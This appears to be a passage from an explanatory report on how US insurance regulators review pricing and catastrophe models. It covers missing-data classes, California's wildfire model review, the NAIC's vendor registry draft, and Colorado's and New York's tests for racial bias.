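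APCIA also warned against dropping such variables, using an example in which a quarter of customers are good risks, a quarter average, a quarter bad, and a quarter unknown. Only some of the unknown quarter pay the wrong price if the insurer uses the variable, but all the good and bad risks do if it drops the variable and charges everyone the average. When Mosley made a similar point in August, McKenney replied that one customer in four was still not getting an accurate rate. APCIA's example is a good argument against banning a variable at a 10 percent threshold, but not against asking the unknown customers for the missing information.

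Insurers also objected to asking because customers may not know their car's horsepower or whether it has a particular safety feature, and may understate their mileage. Collecting and checking the answers also costs money. NAMIC said that customers rarely supply missing data when given the chance, but it gave no figures. McKenney answered that insurers could demand proof, such as a photograph of the odometer, and that a serious misstatement can void a policy.

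That threat deters people from lying but does not make them answer. Suppose half of the homes with unknown roofs have new roofs, with a relativity of 0.50, and half have old roofs, with a relativity of 1.50. The average factor of 1.00 is right for the group. If the insurer writes to everyone and only the owners of new roofs reply, the remaining unknown homes all have old roofs, yet Pennsylvania's proposal would still give them the average of the known factors. The insurer would have to recover the shortfall from its other customers. Asking therefore works best for facts that the insurer can obtain another way if the customer doesn't respond.

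Missing data can also make a model look better in testing than it will be in use. Phil Vigliaturo of Minnesota noted that a model built when a characteristic was available for 60 percent of records might be wrong if the insurer later obtained it for 90 percent, and that the reverse could happen. Washington's insurance department wanted insurers to choose variables based on how often the data would be available at the point of sale, rather than on results from a cleaned-up modeling dataset. A holdout test would not reveal the problem if the modeler had cleaned the holdout data the same way.

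### Why the states did not adopt a common rule

McKenney wanted a standard because his reviewers were arguing the same point separately for each variable and each filing. George Bradner of Connecticut supported him, saying some states caught the problem while others lacked the staff to catch it.

Julie Lederer of Missouri saw no need for CASTF to act. She thought states could use the comments to make their own policies, and that CASTF was very unlikely to agree on one response. Richie Frederick of Florida had said that asking every customer about every missing item was unworkable, and that his state would challenge individual filings instead. Vigliaturo expected any percentage threshold to look arbitrary. His example was drunk-driving convictions, which most drivers don't have. A rule that counted an empty field as missing data would exclude one of the best predictors of claims, unless regulators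 exempted it.

Stolyarov thought existing law was sufficient. The wording of the ban on unfair discrimination dates from 1971, he said, when most information came from the customer or from sources that were easy to verify, but it still allows a department to act against an insurer that penalizes people for system failures or bad data. He considered Pennsylvania's proposal useful guidance that each state could adapt.

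APCIA's Norman Niami cautioned against writing rules based on extreme cases. Christian Citarella of New Hampshire, who chaired CASTF, replied that regulators could most easily agree on extreme cases. His point would have justified a short rule against using system outages or unknown territories, even without agreement on a percentage, but CASTF did not adopt such a rule at the meeting.

Utah's actuary, Tomasz Serbinowski, suggested a broader remedy, in which insurers would tell customers everything they had obtained about them from outside sources. He expected this to cost very little because insurers could include the information with the policy or renewal notice. A vendor's information can be wrong as well as missing, for instance when it does not reflect a recent roof replacement. Serbinowski's proposal would help customers with incorrect records, whom Pennsylvania's thresholds would miss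 because these customers don't count as unknown.

### What Pennsylvania did in 2026

Pennsylvania went ahead by itself. Its guidance applies to personal insurance filings made on or after February 4, 2026, according to *Pennsylvania Issues Filing Guidance for Unknown Risk Classifications* (2026) from AAIS, which prepares standard policy forms and rating information for insurers. The guidance sets much looser limits than McKenney had proposed four months earlier.

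| Share of customers in the unknown class | October 2025 proposal | February 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Allowed | No objection |
| 2.5% to 10% | Ask the customer or disclose | No objection |
| Above 10% but below 40% | Variable not allowed | Department may object |
| 40% or more | Variable not allowed | Insurer should not file the variable |

The filing with no score for 45 percent of policies would still exceed the limit. A variable that is missing for one customer in four, as in APCIA's example, could now be approved. Insurers must also submit information about each unknown class in their rating manual, and the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Submission Checklists* page has an optional spreadsheet for this.

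Counting unknown classes in a manual works well for a GLM, which gives each class its own factor. Some gradient boosting software handles missing values inside the trees, by sending records with a missing value down whichever branch fits the training data better. In Kloese's small tree, an adult driver costs $16 with a prior claim and $6 without one. If the software sent drivers with no claims record down the "prior claim" branch, they would pay 2.67 times as much as drivers known to be claim-free, and the manual might contain no unknown class. A reviewer could find this by running sample customers through the model with the claims field blank.

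CASTF did not make unknown classes a formal project. When someone suggested this in August 2025, two members called it premature. Citarella proposed telematics, rising claim costs from litigation and similar causes, and title insurance as the topics for 2026, according to NAIC minutes from February. By August, a white paper on home insurance rates had become one of CASTF's main subjects, NAMIC reported. Citarella had said that discussion of unknown classes would continue in CASTF's monthly meetings on rate filings, which are closed to the public.

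### Common grounds for objection

An insurer can answer an objection about missing paperwork by sending the paperwork, but if a reviewer objects to a price or a variable in the filing, the insurer has to justify the choice or change it.

| Subject | Concern | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown territory, Pennsylvania | A rate more than 1,000 percent above the known one | Price |
| Missing foreclosure record, Nevada | A factor of 5.0, when a known foreclosure has 1.10 | Price |
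| Consumer score, Pennsylvania | No score for 45 percent of policies | Data |
| Vehicle scores and a flood model, states not named | Variables that might discriminate unfairly | Variables |
| Class definitions, Washington | Vague terms such as "Poor" or "Average" | Wording of the filing |

Citarella described the vehicle scores and flood model in a December 2025 report to CASTF on its closed meetings. The vehicle models used a car's history or, in a newer version, how the car was built. Regulators also discussed which data such models use and what documents should support them. Citarella did not name the insurers, vendors or states, or say whether any state had refused a model.

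The last row is a published ground for objection, so insurers can address it before they file. In *Speed to Market Tools for P&C Class Definitions* (2019), the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner warns insurers about vague terms in complex rules for assigning customers to classes. The advice applies to any model whose output is a label, though it isn't specific to machine learning. For example, if a plan charges more for a roof in "poor" condition, a reviewer needs to know what counts as poor.

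Reviewers could find most of these problems in the rating plan without understanding the model behind it. They could object to a factor of 5.0, for example, without examining the model's trees. Maryland also refused Allstate's plan because of how it treated similar customers, not because of the mathematics. These examples may not be typical, though, because an absurd factor is easy to describe at a public meeting, while faults such as overfitting are more likely to appear in confidential reports.

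### How refusals disappear from view

The territory filing shows why disapprovals are a poor measure of what reviewers stop. The department withheld approval until the insurer removed the factor, then approved the filing. A count of final decisions would include it as an ordinary approval, and only the objections and replies, where these are public, would show that the department had forced a change. The count would also miss withdrawals such as Allstate's in Maryland.

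The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Approved Rate and Form Filings* page directs the public to filings the department has approved. A collection of approved filings leaves out the plans that never won approval, which are most likely to show what the department will not accept.

Dollar totals don't fill the gap. Pennsylvania blocked $227.9 million in property and casualty rate increases in 2025, including $91 million for personal car insurance, according to CollisionWeek's *Pennsylvania Regulators Block $91 Million in Auto Insurance Rate Increases* (2026). The total combines outright rejections with negotiated reductions. It also measures how much less insurers could collect overall, so it might leave out cases where the department forced an insurer to charge some customers less and others more.

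The number of objections is no better as a measure. An objection can be a request for a missing page or a challenge to the whole model, and a careful reviewer who splits one question into five parts will appear to have found five problems.

The NAIC's shared reviews are also confidential. In December 2025, Larry Steinert of Indiana asked whether the NAIC's model review team alerts regulators when it finds a fundamental flaw. Dorothy Andrews, by then at the NAIC, answered that the team documents every issue in its report. At the same meeting, Citarella corrected a consulting firm's claim, made in a webinar, that the team had accepted the firm's model. The team never accepts models. An insurer considering buying the model could not have checked the firm's claim against the report.

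## Vendor models and trade secrets: California's wildfire model rules

A regulator's approval is a strong selling point for a vendor's model, since each insurer that buys the model has to get its own filing past reviewers. Reviewers find a bought model harder to examine than one the insurer built, because the department has legal power over the insurer, but the vendor holds the formula and the data and employs the staff who can explain them. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department told other regulators in August 2026 that insurers do not see their vendors' data sets and model details, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

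A reviewer can send objections to the insurer to pass on to the vendor, or ask the vendor to file the model directly, which keeps the formula from both the insurer and competitors. A vendor that neither answers the objections nor files the model risks losing its customers in the state. Minutes from NAIC (2025) describe a bulletin that would have told insurers to stop using a vendor. Regulators drafted the bulletin but dropped it when the missing information arrived soon afterward. The threat worked, but carrying it out would probably have forced every insurer that used the product to refile its prices.

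California's insurance department took a different approach to wildfire loss models, offering to examine them before any insurer files rates based on them.

### Catastrophe models and property scores

A catastrophe model simulates events that have not happened. For wildfire, it generates a large number of possible fires, estimates how likely each one is and how far it would spread, works out the damage to each insured building, and applies the policies' deductibles and limits. The result is an average annual loss:

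average annual loss = Σ (yearly chance of fire i × insurer's loss from fire i)

Take an insurer with 10,000 homes and a model with only three fires:

| Simulated fire | Yearly chance | Insurer's loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 10 | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Large | 1 in 50 | $30 million | $600,000 |
| Extreme | 1 in 500 | $400 million | $800,000 |

The average annual loss is $1.6 million, or $160 per home. Past claims are a poor guide to this figure. Twenty years of records have a 96 percent chance of containing no extreme fire, in which case their average would typically leave out half the expected loss. If the records contain one, it adds $20 million a year to the average, or $2,000 per home.

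Rare events also make the model hard to test. If the true chance of the extreme fire were 1 in 250, the average annual loss would be $2.4 million, or 50 percent higher. But there would still be a 92 percent chance of seeing no such fire in 20 years. A reviewer therefore can't determine which probability is right from holdout data and has to judge the science behind the simulation.

A machine learning score for a property is closer to the pricing models that reviewers already know. Vendors build it much as they build a credit-based insurance score, but they use details such as roof material or nearby brush, taken from aerial images and property records. Suppose the score gives 2,000 of the 10,000 homes a relativity of 3.0 and the other 8,000 a relativity of 0.5. The average is still 1.0, so the insurer collects the same $1.6 million, but owners in the first group each pay $480 for wildfire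 and those in the second each pay $80.

An error in the total makes the insurer's rates excessive or inadequate, while errors in the scores make some owners pay for other people's risk, which is unfair discrimination. Reviewers can test the scores on holdout claims, but as with hailstorms, these claims should come from fires that aren't in the training data.

Insurers can use the same catastrophe model for both purposes, since it also estimates a loss for each building. California's reviewers therefore have to ask what kind of model it is and what the insurer is using it for.

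### From historical averages to the 2024 regulation

Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get approval before changing home and car insurance rates. It also makes their rate applications public and lets consumers challenge them. Under the state insurance department's regulations, home insurers had to estimate catastrophe losses by averaging at least 20 years of past claims. They could use catastrophe models for earthquakes and the fires that follow them, but not for wildfires.

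Insurers complained that the old averages understated the current danger, and some stopped selling. Allstate stopped issuing new home policies in California in 2022 and later sought an average rate increase of 34 percent for more than 350,000 policyholders, Insurance Journal reported.

The department finalized a regulation in December 2024 that took effect on January 2, 2025. A home insurer can now use a wildfire model to project its total losses if it commits to writing more policies in fire-prone areas. The regulation also created a review called the pre-application required information determination (PRID). In this review, an official called the model advisor decides what information about a model an insurer must submit when it files rates based on that model.

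### The review before the filing

The California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Someone, usually the vendor, petitions the model advisor to review a specific version of a model. Others have three business days to comment.
2. If the advisor starts a review, anyone can petition within five business days to take part.
3. Every participant becomes bound by a nondisclosure agreement and a protective order before the vendor hands anything over.
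4. The vendor supplies documents, gives presentations, answers questions and runs the model on test cases that the advisor chooses.
5. The advisor issues the list of required information. It stays confidential unless an insurer files a complete rate application that relies on the model.

The procedure is voluntary and open to both models that project total costs and models that divide costs among properties. The department chose to start with models that project wildfire totals. It does not require a new review of a property-level model that it examined closely in a recent rate filing.

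In wildfire reviews, the advisor uses the California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025), which covers technical guidelines, disclosures and test cases. The regulation requires a model to use the best available scientific information, including information on how measures to reduce fire risk work for a single property, a community and the wider landscape.

Verisk, whose data scientists had explained boosted trees to regulators, was the first company to submit a model. The review began on February 20, 2025, and took five months. The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination (PRID)* (2025) describes 13 sessions with the vendor and public participants, which began with an overview and a demonstration and then covered each component of the model. The advisor, Kara Voss, also examined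 logs of the model's inputs and outputs, Verisk's version control records, and a test of how the model turns addresses into map locations.

Voss then gave data and instructions to Verisk for testing how the model's results respond to vegetation, building and parcel characteristics, and policy terms. A test of this kind might add brush against a house's walls, which should raise the predicted loss, and then increase the deductible, which should lower it. Voss concluded that the results "logically align with the methodology" and that the model met the regulatory standards.

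Tests like these can catch a model whose predicted losses move in the wrong direction, but they are weaker evidence about the level of losses. In the three-fire example, doubling the chance of the extreme fire would raise the average loss by half, and the model would still respond correctly to brush and deductibles. Voss also considered Verisk's own validation results, which may be evidence about the level, but the notice includes no figures from them.

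The California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* page listed four models in April 2026:

| Model | Status |
|---|---|
| Verisk, version 4.0.0 | Determination issued July 24, 2025 |
| Karen Clark & Company, version 3.0 | Determination issued July 31, 2025 |
| Moody's, version 2.0 | Determination issued |
| Cotality, version 25.1 | Under review |

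### Consumer Watchdog's objections

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group whose founder wrote Proposition 103, opposed the procedure while the department was still drafting it. In its comments, Consumer Watchdog (2024) argued that the review would only decide what to disclose, so the department would not have to approve a model or make the vendor prove it reliable and unbiased. It also objected that the regulation set no minimum for what had to be made public, that the process discouraged independent experts, and that models already in use could avoid review for up to four years.

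The department replies that the procedure allows "rigorous public review with built-in confidentiality protections". Vendors defend secrecy on commercial grounds. In *Big Data, AI and the Rate-Making Revolution Can Mean Intellectual Property Trouble*, the lawyer Tosaris (2024) wrote that vendors are generally willing to show regulators sensitive material but not to have it made public. That was a particular problem in California, where the department had historically held that everything in a rate application should be public. Under the new procedure, a vendor can find out what it would have to disclose before any of it becomes public, and can keep the model out of California filings if the disclosures would reveal too much.

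Some of the objections look weaker now that reviews have taken place. The advisor used a common checklist for wildfire models, and the Verisk review covered much more than what to disclose. But the department is inconsistent about what a determination is. It describes one in the Q&A as a list of required information, but in the Verisk notice as also establishing that the model meets the standards. An insurer could reasonably present that as an approval.

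Consumer Watchdog's complaint about secrecy is partly right. Participants can see confidential material but can't discuss it with outsiders, and a scientist who missed the five-day window has to wait for an insurer to file. Even then, the public gets only the information on the advisor's list. But the models are not entirely secret. The department's notice names Consumer Watchdog as a party to the review of Verisk's model, so the group could question that model directly.

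Outside participation in these reviews has been uneven. The California Department of Insurance addressed its *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) for the Karen Clark model only to the company, which suggests that no outside group took part. An insurance services firm and a community fire-safety group joined the Cotality review.

Consumer Watchdog also tried to stop the regulation on procedural grounds. California's Office of Administrative Law normally checks whether a new regulation is necessary, authorized, clear and consistent with existing ones, but the department claimed an exemption for regulations that set rates. Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Commissioner Seeks to Avoid State Review of Regulation* describes a letter of December 5, 2024, in which the group argued that an optional model review sets no rates and is not an integral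 part of setting them. The group made the same argument about the commitments to write more policies, since no insurer has to use a catastrophe model. The regulation still took effect four weeks later.

### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida has had a permanent body for this work since 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology is a panel of experts in fields such as meteorology, engineering, statistics and actuarial science. It publishes and regularly revises standards for hurricane models. A vendor answers each standard in writing, a team of specialists inspects the model at the vendor's offices, and the commission votes on whether to accept it.

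| | California, wildfire | Florida, hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Review before insurers can use a model | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Who reviews | A department official, with outside participants | A standing commission and its inspection team |
| Result | A list of information insurers must file | A vote to accept or refuse the model |
| Vendor's trade secrets | Public if they are on the list and an insurer files | Confidential |

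Florida's system addresses several of Consumer Watchdog's complaints, because the standards are uniform and every model has to meet them. It is less open about trade secrets, which the commission can discuss in closed sessions. But the state also paid for a public hurricane model, built at Florida International University, so it has an estimate to compare with the vendors'. A large gap between the two gives a reviewer something specific to ask about, though agreement does not prove the vendor's model right.

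The commission tested the model on Florida's storms and buildings, and its vote covers hurricane losses in that state. An insurer in Texas might cite the vote as a sign of quality, even though the model could produce different errors under a different mix of building codes.

Both states also have to deal with new model versions. A California determination lasts four years unless the vendor substantively changes the model. A vendor may put off an improvement to keep its determination, or may argue that a change is too small to count. New versions can appear well within four years. Cotality presented version 22.1 of its model at a public webinar in June 2025, and by November the department had a petition to review version 25.1.

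### Vendors that file for many insurers

A vendor can also register with a state as a rating or advisory organization, a category meant for bodies that collect loss data and prepare rating information for insurers. It then files its model once, and insurers refer to that filing in their own. ZestyAI, which sells property risk scores, files its models this way. Its *Becoming "Approval-Ready"* (2025) advertises a growing record of approvals that insurers "can reference as precedent". It also estimates that each objection after the first adds about two months to a filing in a prior approval state. That figure needs some caution because ZestyAI sells a tool for avoiding objections, but it shows why insurers would pay for a model that reviewers have already seen.

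States differ in what vendors can file and how much of it stays secret. According to Tosaris, California's advisory organizations can prepare rating plans and relativities but can't file them, while Massachusetts lets rating organizations file rates. Massachusetts treats everything in a filing as public once it has made a decision, although its law seems more protective of trade secrets. In 2006 the state's commissioner refused to strike a report containing confidential rating information from the record of a rate case, because anyone who wanted to challenge the rates had to be able to evaluate the methods behind them.

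A shared approval saves work, but an insurer can use an approved score in a way that nobody reviewed. Suppose a score adds 30 percent to the price of insuring a house with brush nearby, and the reviewer finds that this matches the claims data. An insurer then adds the score to a plan that already charges 20 percent more in brushy areas. The owner pays 1.56 times the base price (1.30 × 1.20) and is charged twice for some of the same risk. Reviewers would not see this in the vendor's filing, because the problem is in the insurer's plan. One state might also accept the score as a rating factor while another prohibits insurers from using it to refuse a policy.

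Updates are harder to notice in a property score than in a catastrophe model with numbered versions. If the vendor buys newer aerial photographs, customers' scores can change even if the formula stays the same.

Regulators also doubt that these vendors are advisory organizations. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, said in August 2026 that vendors in his state had been filing as advisory organizations without really being advisory organizations. He could revoke their registrations, make them withdraw, or look for an alternative. Arizona has created a separate category for data and model vendors.

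### The NAIC's draft framework

The NAIC has been drafting a common alternative. The first draft, released in December 2025, would have required certain vendors to register before insurers could use their products in pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing and other functions that directly affect customers, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). After receiving 23 comment letters, the working group narrowed the scope to pricing and underwriting in March 2026 and began calling the registration process a registry.

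The current draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), dates from July 8, 2026, and covers only property and casualty insurance. It would encourage vendors to join a registry run by the NAIC but would not require them to. Those that joined would describe how they govern their data and models, list the insurers that buy from them, and answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. Separately, any vendor data or model that an insurer used would have to be included in a filing by either the insurer or the vendor. The draft drew 11 comment letters, and regulators discussed the main objections on August 12.

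| Provision | Objection | Regulators' position |
|---|---|---|
| The registry shows which insurers use which vendors | American InsurTech Council: this would expose business relationships | McKenney and Stolyarov: rate filings already make them public |
| A state may bar a model if the vendor withholds information | APCIA: the registry may not be voluntary in practice | Ommen: the alternative is to work through each state's law |
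| A senior leader certifies each year that the products comply with the law wherever insurers use them | Verisk and ZestyAI: vendors do not control how insurers use them | Wanchin Chou of Connecticut: vendors have more staff than regulators and should take ownership |
| Vendors report material changes to a model | Commenters: the term needs an objective definition | To be considered in the next revision |
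| State law decides what stays confidential | ZestyAI: vendors should not have to file where they get less protection than insurers | The NAIC would send confidential material only to states able to protect it |

The vendors have the better argument on certification. As ZestyAI's Bryan Rehor pointed out, one insurer can use a model lawfully while another uses it unlawfully. No vendor could rule out the double charge for brush, for example. A vendor could more reasonably certify that its model works as documented and list the uses it has tested. The insurer would then have to justify any other use.

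NAMIC questioned the need for the framework, saying its members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. The bulletin regulators drafted in 2025 suggests that some departments have had trouble, even if insurers have not. Mary Block of Vermont said the project began because insurers and vendors had complained about the lack of uniform rules.

The draft leaves insurers fully responsible for the models they buy and requires them to test whether each one suits their own customers. McKenney also wanted assurance that insurers understood their models, yet he saw an advantage in vendors being able to give regulators information that they kept from insurers. An insurer can test a model's predictions on its own claims without seeing the formula, but it would have more difficulty giving a rational explanation for a variable that the vendor hasn't disclosed.

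A vendor could register a model without anyone having reviewed it. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the working group, agreed with a commenter who described the registry as a store of information, with help for states that ask. A Maryland regulator asked whether one state could see the concerns another had raised about a vendor's filing, and Lapham was not sure the draft provided for it. States that use the NAIC's model review team already share its confidential reports. Without a similar provision, a department could use the registry to find out who uses a model, but not to see the concerns other states had raised about it.

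Lapham hoped to have a final version ready for the fall. The working group scheduled a meeting for November 16, 2026, according to the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* page, but the NAIC had not publicly confirmed an adoption date by early December.

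## Testing prices for racial bias: Colorado and New York

A pricing model can pass an actuarial review without anyone measuring whether it sets higher prices for one racial group than another. Insurers don't record customers' race, reviewers compare prices with expected costs, and CASTF left disparate impact outside the scope of its white paper. In Washington, DC, actuaries at the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking had approved all the car insurance rates in use. The department had also examined several insurers' models and concluded that they worked as intended and contained no factor that would directly introduce bias. It still could not tell whether the models produced unintentional bias, according to its *Report on Market Conduct Examination*.

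A pricing factor can affect racial groups differently without mentioning race. About 74 percent of white households in the United States owned their homes, compared with 45 percent of Black and Latino households, according to 2013 census figures that the department cited. A car insurance discount for homeowners therefore goes more often to white customers, even if homeowners make fewer claims. Federal law doesn't settle whether that is unfair. The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not define unfair discrimination, as the Casualty Actuarial Society noted in *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (2022). Colorado and New York have each written their own answer.

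### Three tests of the same prices

Take two groups of drivers, equal in size. In group A, half the drivers have expected claims of $420 a year and half have expected claims of $780, so the average is $600. In group B, everyone has expected claims of $420. The insurer wants a loss ratio of 0.60, so that claims equal 60 percent of premiums. It could set prices in three ways:

- *By each driver's own cost.* Low-cost drivers pay $700 and high-cost drivers pay $1,300.
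- *By a proxy for the group.* The insurer finds a characteristic that identifies group A, charges all its members $1,000, and charges group B $700.
- *One price.* Everyone pays $850.

| Pricing | Average premium, A and B | Loss ratio, A and B | Equal average premiums? | Equal loss ratios? | Same price for the same expected cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost | $1,000 and $700 | 0.60 and 0.60 | No | Yes | Yes |
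| Proxy | $1,000 and $700 | 0.60 and 0.60 | No | Yes | No |
| One price | $850 and $850 | 0.71 and 0.49 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two methods produce identical averages and loss ratios, although the second is a pure proxy. Under it, low-cost drivers in group A pay $300 more than drivers in group B who cost the same. Only the last column distinguishes the two methods, and it is the hardest to fill in with real data because nobody observes a driver's expected cost. An analyst has to estimate it with a model, which may rely on the disputed characteristic.

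Prices also cannot pass both of the first two tests if the groups' average claims differ. If both groups pay the same average premium P, their loss ratios are 600/P and 420/P, which are never equal.

### Colorado's law and the rules under it

Colorado's law, SB 21-169, took effect in September 2021. It concerns "external consumer data", such as credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership, education and occupation, and models that use such data. Under the definition in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), unfair discrimination includes using the data or model when all of these are true:

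- It is correlated with race or another protected characteristic, such as religion, sex or disability.
- Using it has a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group.
- That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

Because the third condition takes cost into account, pricing by each driver's own cost should be lawful even though group A pays more on average. Pricing by the proxy might also be allowed under this condition if the state compared only group totals, since group A's higher premiums match its higher claims.

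The law covers marketing, underwriting and claims as well as pricing. It exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial insurance, but it does cover small business policies with premiums of $10,000 or less. Insurers do not have to collect anyone's race. They also don't have to test long-standing underwriting practices unless they are part of a model that uses external data.

The insurance commissioner implements the ban on discriminatory uses of external data by adopting rules for each type of insurance. The first rule applied only to life insurers and took effect in November 2023. The commissioner extended it to car and health insurers on August 20, 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), and the extension took effect that October. The rule does not cover home insurance, although the law does.

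The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) mostly covers how insurers supervise their models. It requires a program overseen by the board, an up-to-date inventory of external data and models, and a way to give customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. For car insurers, external data includes telematics. Car insurers' first full compliance reports were due on July 1, 2026. An officer must attest that the insurer complies, or the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem. The law protects many groups, but the rule requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only with respect to race.

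The rule also requires insurers to describe the statistical tests they have run under the state's requirements, but nearly five years after the law took effect, Colorado had not adopted an official test. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from this item in their 2024 and 2025 reports but expected the description in later ones, according to its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025). It extended the waiver on June 10, 2026, and the new version covers life, car and health insurers until the state adopts a testing regulation for each, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The law and the supervision rule are binding even without an official test.

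Colorado had begun work on testing car insurance prices for racial bias. In January 2026 officials told legislators that car insurers had proposed a testing framework and that some had supplied detailed pricing data, according to the Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' *Department of Regulatory Agencies SMART Act Hearing* (2026). The public may never see individual insurers' results, because the law makes everything insurers submit confidential and shields it from subpoenas. The commissioner can, however, publish combined figures.

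### The test Colorado drafted in 2023

Colorado did publish a draft test for life insurers in September 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* sets out these steps for premiums:

1. Estimate each customer's race from their name and address.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the premium per $1,000 of coverage from race. The insurer may control for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use.
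3. Continue only if a group's difference from white customers has a p-value below 0.05 and its rate is at least 5 percent above the average for all policies.
4. Fit two more regressions with all the insurer's variables, one including race and one without it. If the coefficient of any external variable differs between the two, that variable is unfairly discriminatory and the insurer has to fix the problem.

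A parallel test for rejected applications used a threshold of five percentage points.

In the two-group example, group A's average premium of $1,000 is about 18 percent above the overall average of $850. Both the cost-based prices and the proxy would therefore reach the last step if the permitted controls did not explain the gap. No step uses claims, although the law's definition refers to losses. Leaving out claims is easier to defend for life insurance, where most deaths come long after the insurer sets the price, than it would be for car insurance.

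The last step has more serious flaws. It sets no minimum for how much a coefficient must change, though adding a correlated variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients a little. It also models the wrong outcome. When the FTC tested credit scores, it added race to a model of *claims*. Colorado's draft adds race to a model of the insurer's *premiums*, which the insurer calculates without using race. If the regression reproduced the insurer's formula exactly, adding race would change nothing, even if one of the variables was a strong proxy for race. A difference would appear only where the regression oversimplified the formula, as a linear regression would oversimplify a GBM. The test could therefore miss a proxy in a simple model and flag a harmless variable in a complicated one.

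### New York's three steps

New York's Department of Financial Services took a less prescriptive approach in a circular letter of July 11, 2024. The letter covers underwriting and pricing by all insurers authorized in the state. Newsday put the number of supervised companies at roughly 1,960. As Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, explain, an insurer that uses external data or AI should go through these steps:

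1. Check whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it doesn't, the assessment ends.
2. If it does, look for a legitimate and lawful reason for the difference. If there is none, change the model and start again.
3. If there is a reason, search for a less discriminatory alternative that would still reasonably meet the insurer's business needs. If one exists, adopt it and return to the first step. If not, repeat the search at least once a year.

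The insurer should do this before using a model, at regular intervals afterward, and whenever it makes a material change. It also has to be able to explain how each variable logically relates to the customer's risk, a requirement similar to the NAIC's rational explanation.

New York suggests several statistics, which Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) lists. One is the adverse impact ratio, which suits yes-or-no decisions. If an insurer accepts 60 percent of applicants from one group and 80 percent from another, the ratio is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. For prices, an insurer could use the standardized mean difference:

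(average premium of group A − average premium of group B) / standard deviation of premiums

With a gap of $300 and a standard deviation of $600, the result is 0.5. New York doesn't set a value at which any of these statistics indicates discrimination, so two insurers with the same result could reach different conclusions.

The first step is also ambiguous about whom to compare, because it refers to "similarly situated" customers. If that means customers with the same expected cost, the cost-based prices in the example show no adverse effect and the assessment ends. If the insurer instead compares the groups' average premiums, the assessment continues to the second step, where the difference in claims would probably justify the prices, and then to the third.

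The third step has no counterpart in ordinary rate review. A rate that accurately reflects cost normally passes, but here an insurer has to ask whether it could price nearly as accurately with a smaller gap. Suppose it tries three versions of a model:

| Version | Gini index | Group A's average premium compared with group B's |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 30.0 | 1.43 times |
| Without home ownership | 29.8 | 1.36 times |
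| Without home ownership or credit score | 27.0 | 1.25 times |

The second version is almost as accurate as the first and narrows the gap, so the insurer would have trouble justifying the first. The third is a harder choice, because New York lets the insurer decide how much accuracy its business needs. Sometimes a search finds no good alternative, as the FTC's did for credit scores.

New York issued the letter as guidance. It signals the department's enforcement priorities, according to Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Any penalty would have to be based on the state's insurance law, which already prohibits unfair discrimination, but the department can examine an insurer's models and ask for its test records. After receiving comments on a draft, the department dropped its expectation that insurers prove external data were not a proxy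 for a protected group. Under the final text, insurers evaluate how strongly the data correlate with membership in a protected group and, if they find a correlation, consider whether a legitimate business need requires the data.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

All of these tests need each customer's race, which insurers do not have. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the racial makeup of people who share the customer's surname, according to census tables, and then adjusts for the first name and the census block where the customer lives:

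P(race given names and block) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(first name given race) × P(block given race)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the analyst scales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, suppose there are only two groups, and 60 percent of people with the customer's surname are Black and 40 percent are white. Of every 100,000 Black residents of the country, 3 live on the customer's block, compared with 1 of every 100,000 white residents. The weights are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the probability that the customer is Black is 1.8/2.2, or 82 percent. If the customer's first name is twice as common among white people as among Black people, the second weight doubles to 0.8 and the probability falls to 69 percent. The multiplication assumes that, within each racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live.

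The DC study gave each person the most likely label. If 100 people each had a 69 percent probability of being Black, this method would count all 100 as Black. If the probabilities were right on average, only about 69 would be. The study also could not match about 6 percent of addresses to a census block, so it used only names for those customers.

If mistakes in labeling customers' race are unrelated to price, they make the price gap look smaller. Suppose Black customers pay an average of $1,000 and white customers $700. If 20 percent of the people labeled Black are white, and 10 percent of those labeled white are Black, the measured averages are $940 and $730. The gap appears to be $210 instead of $300.

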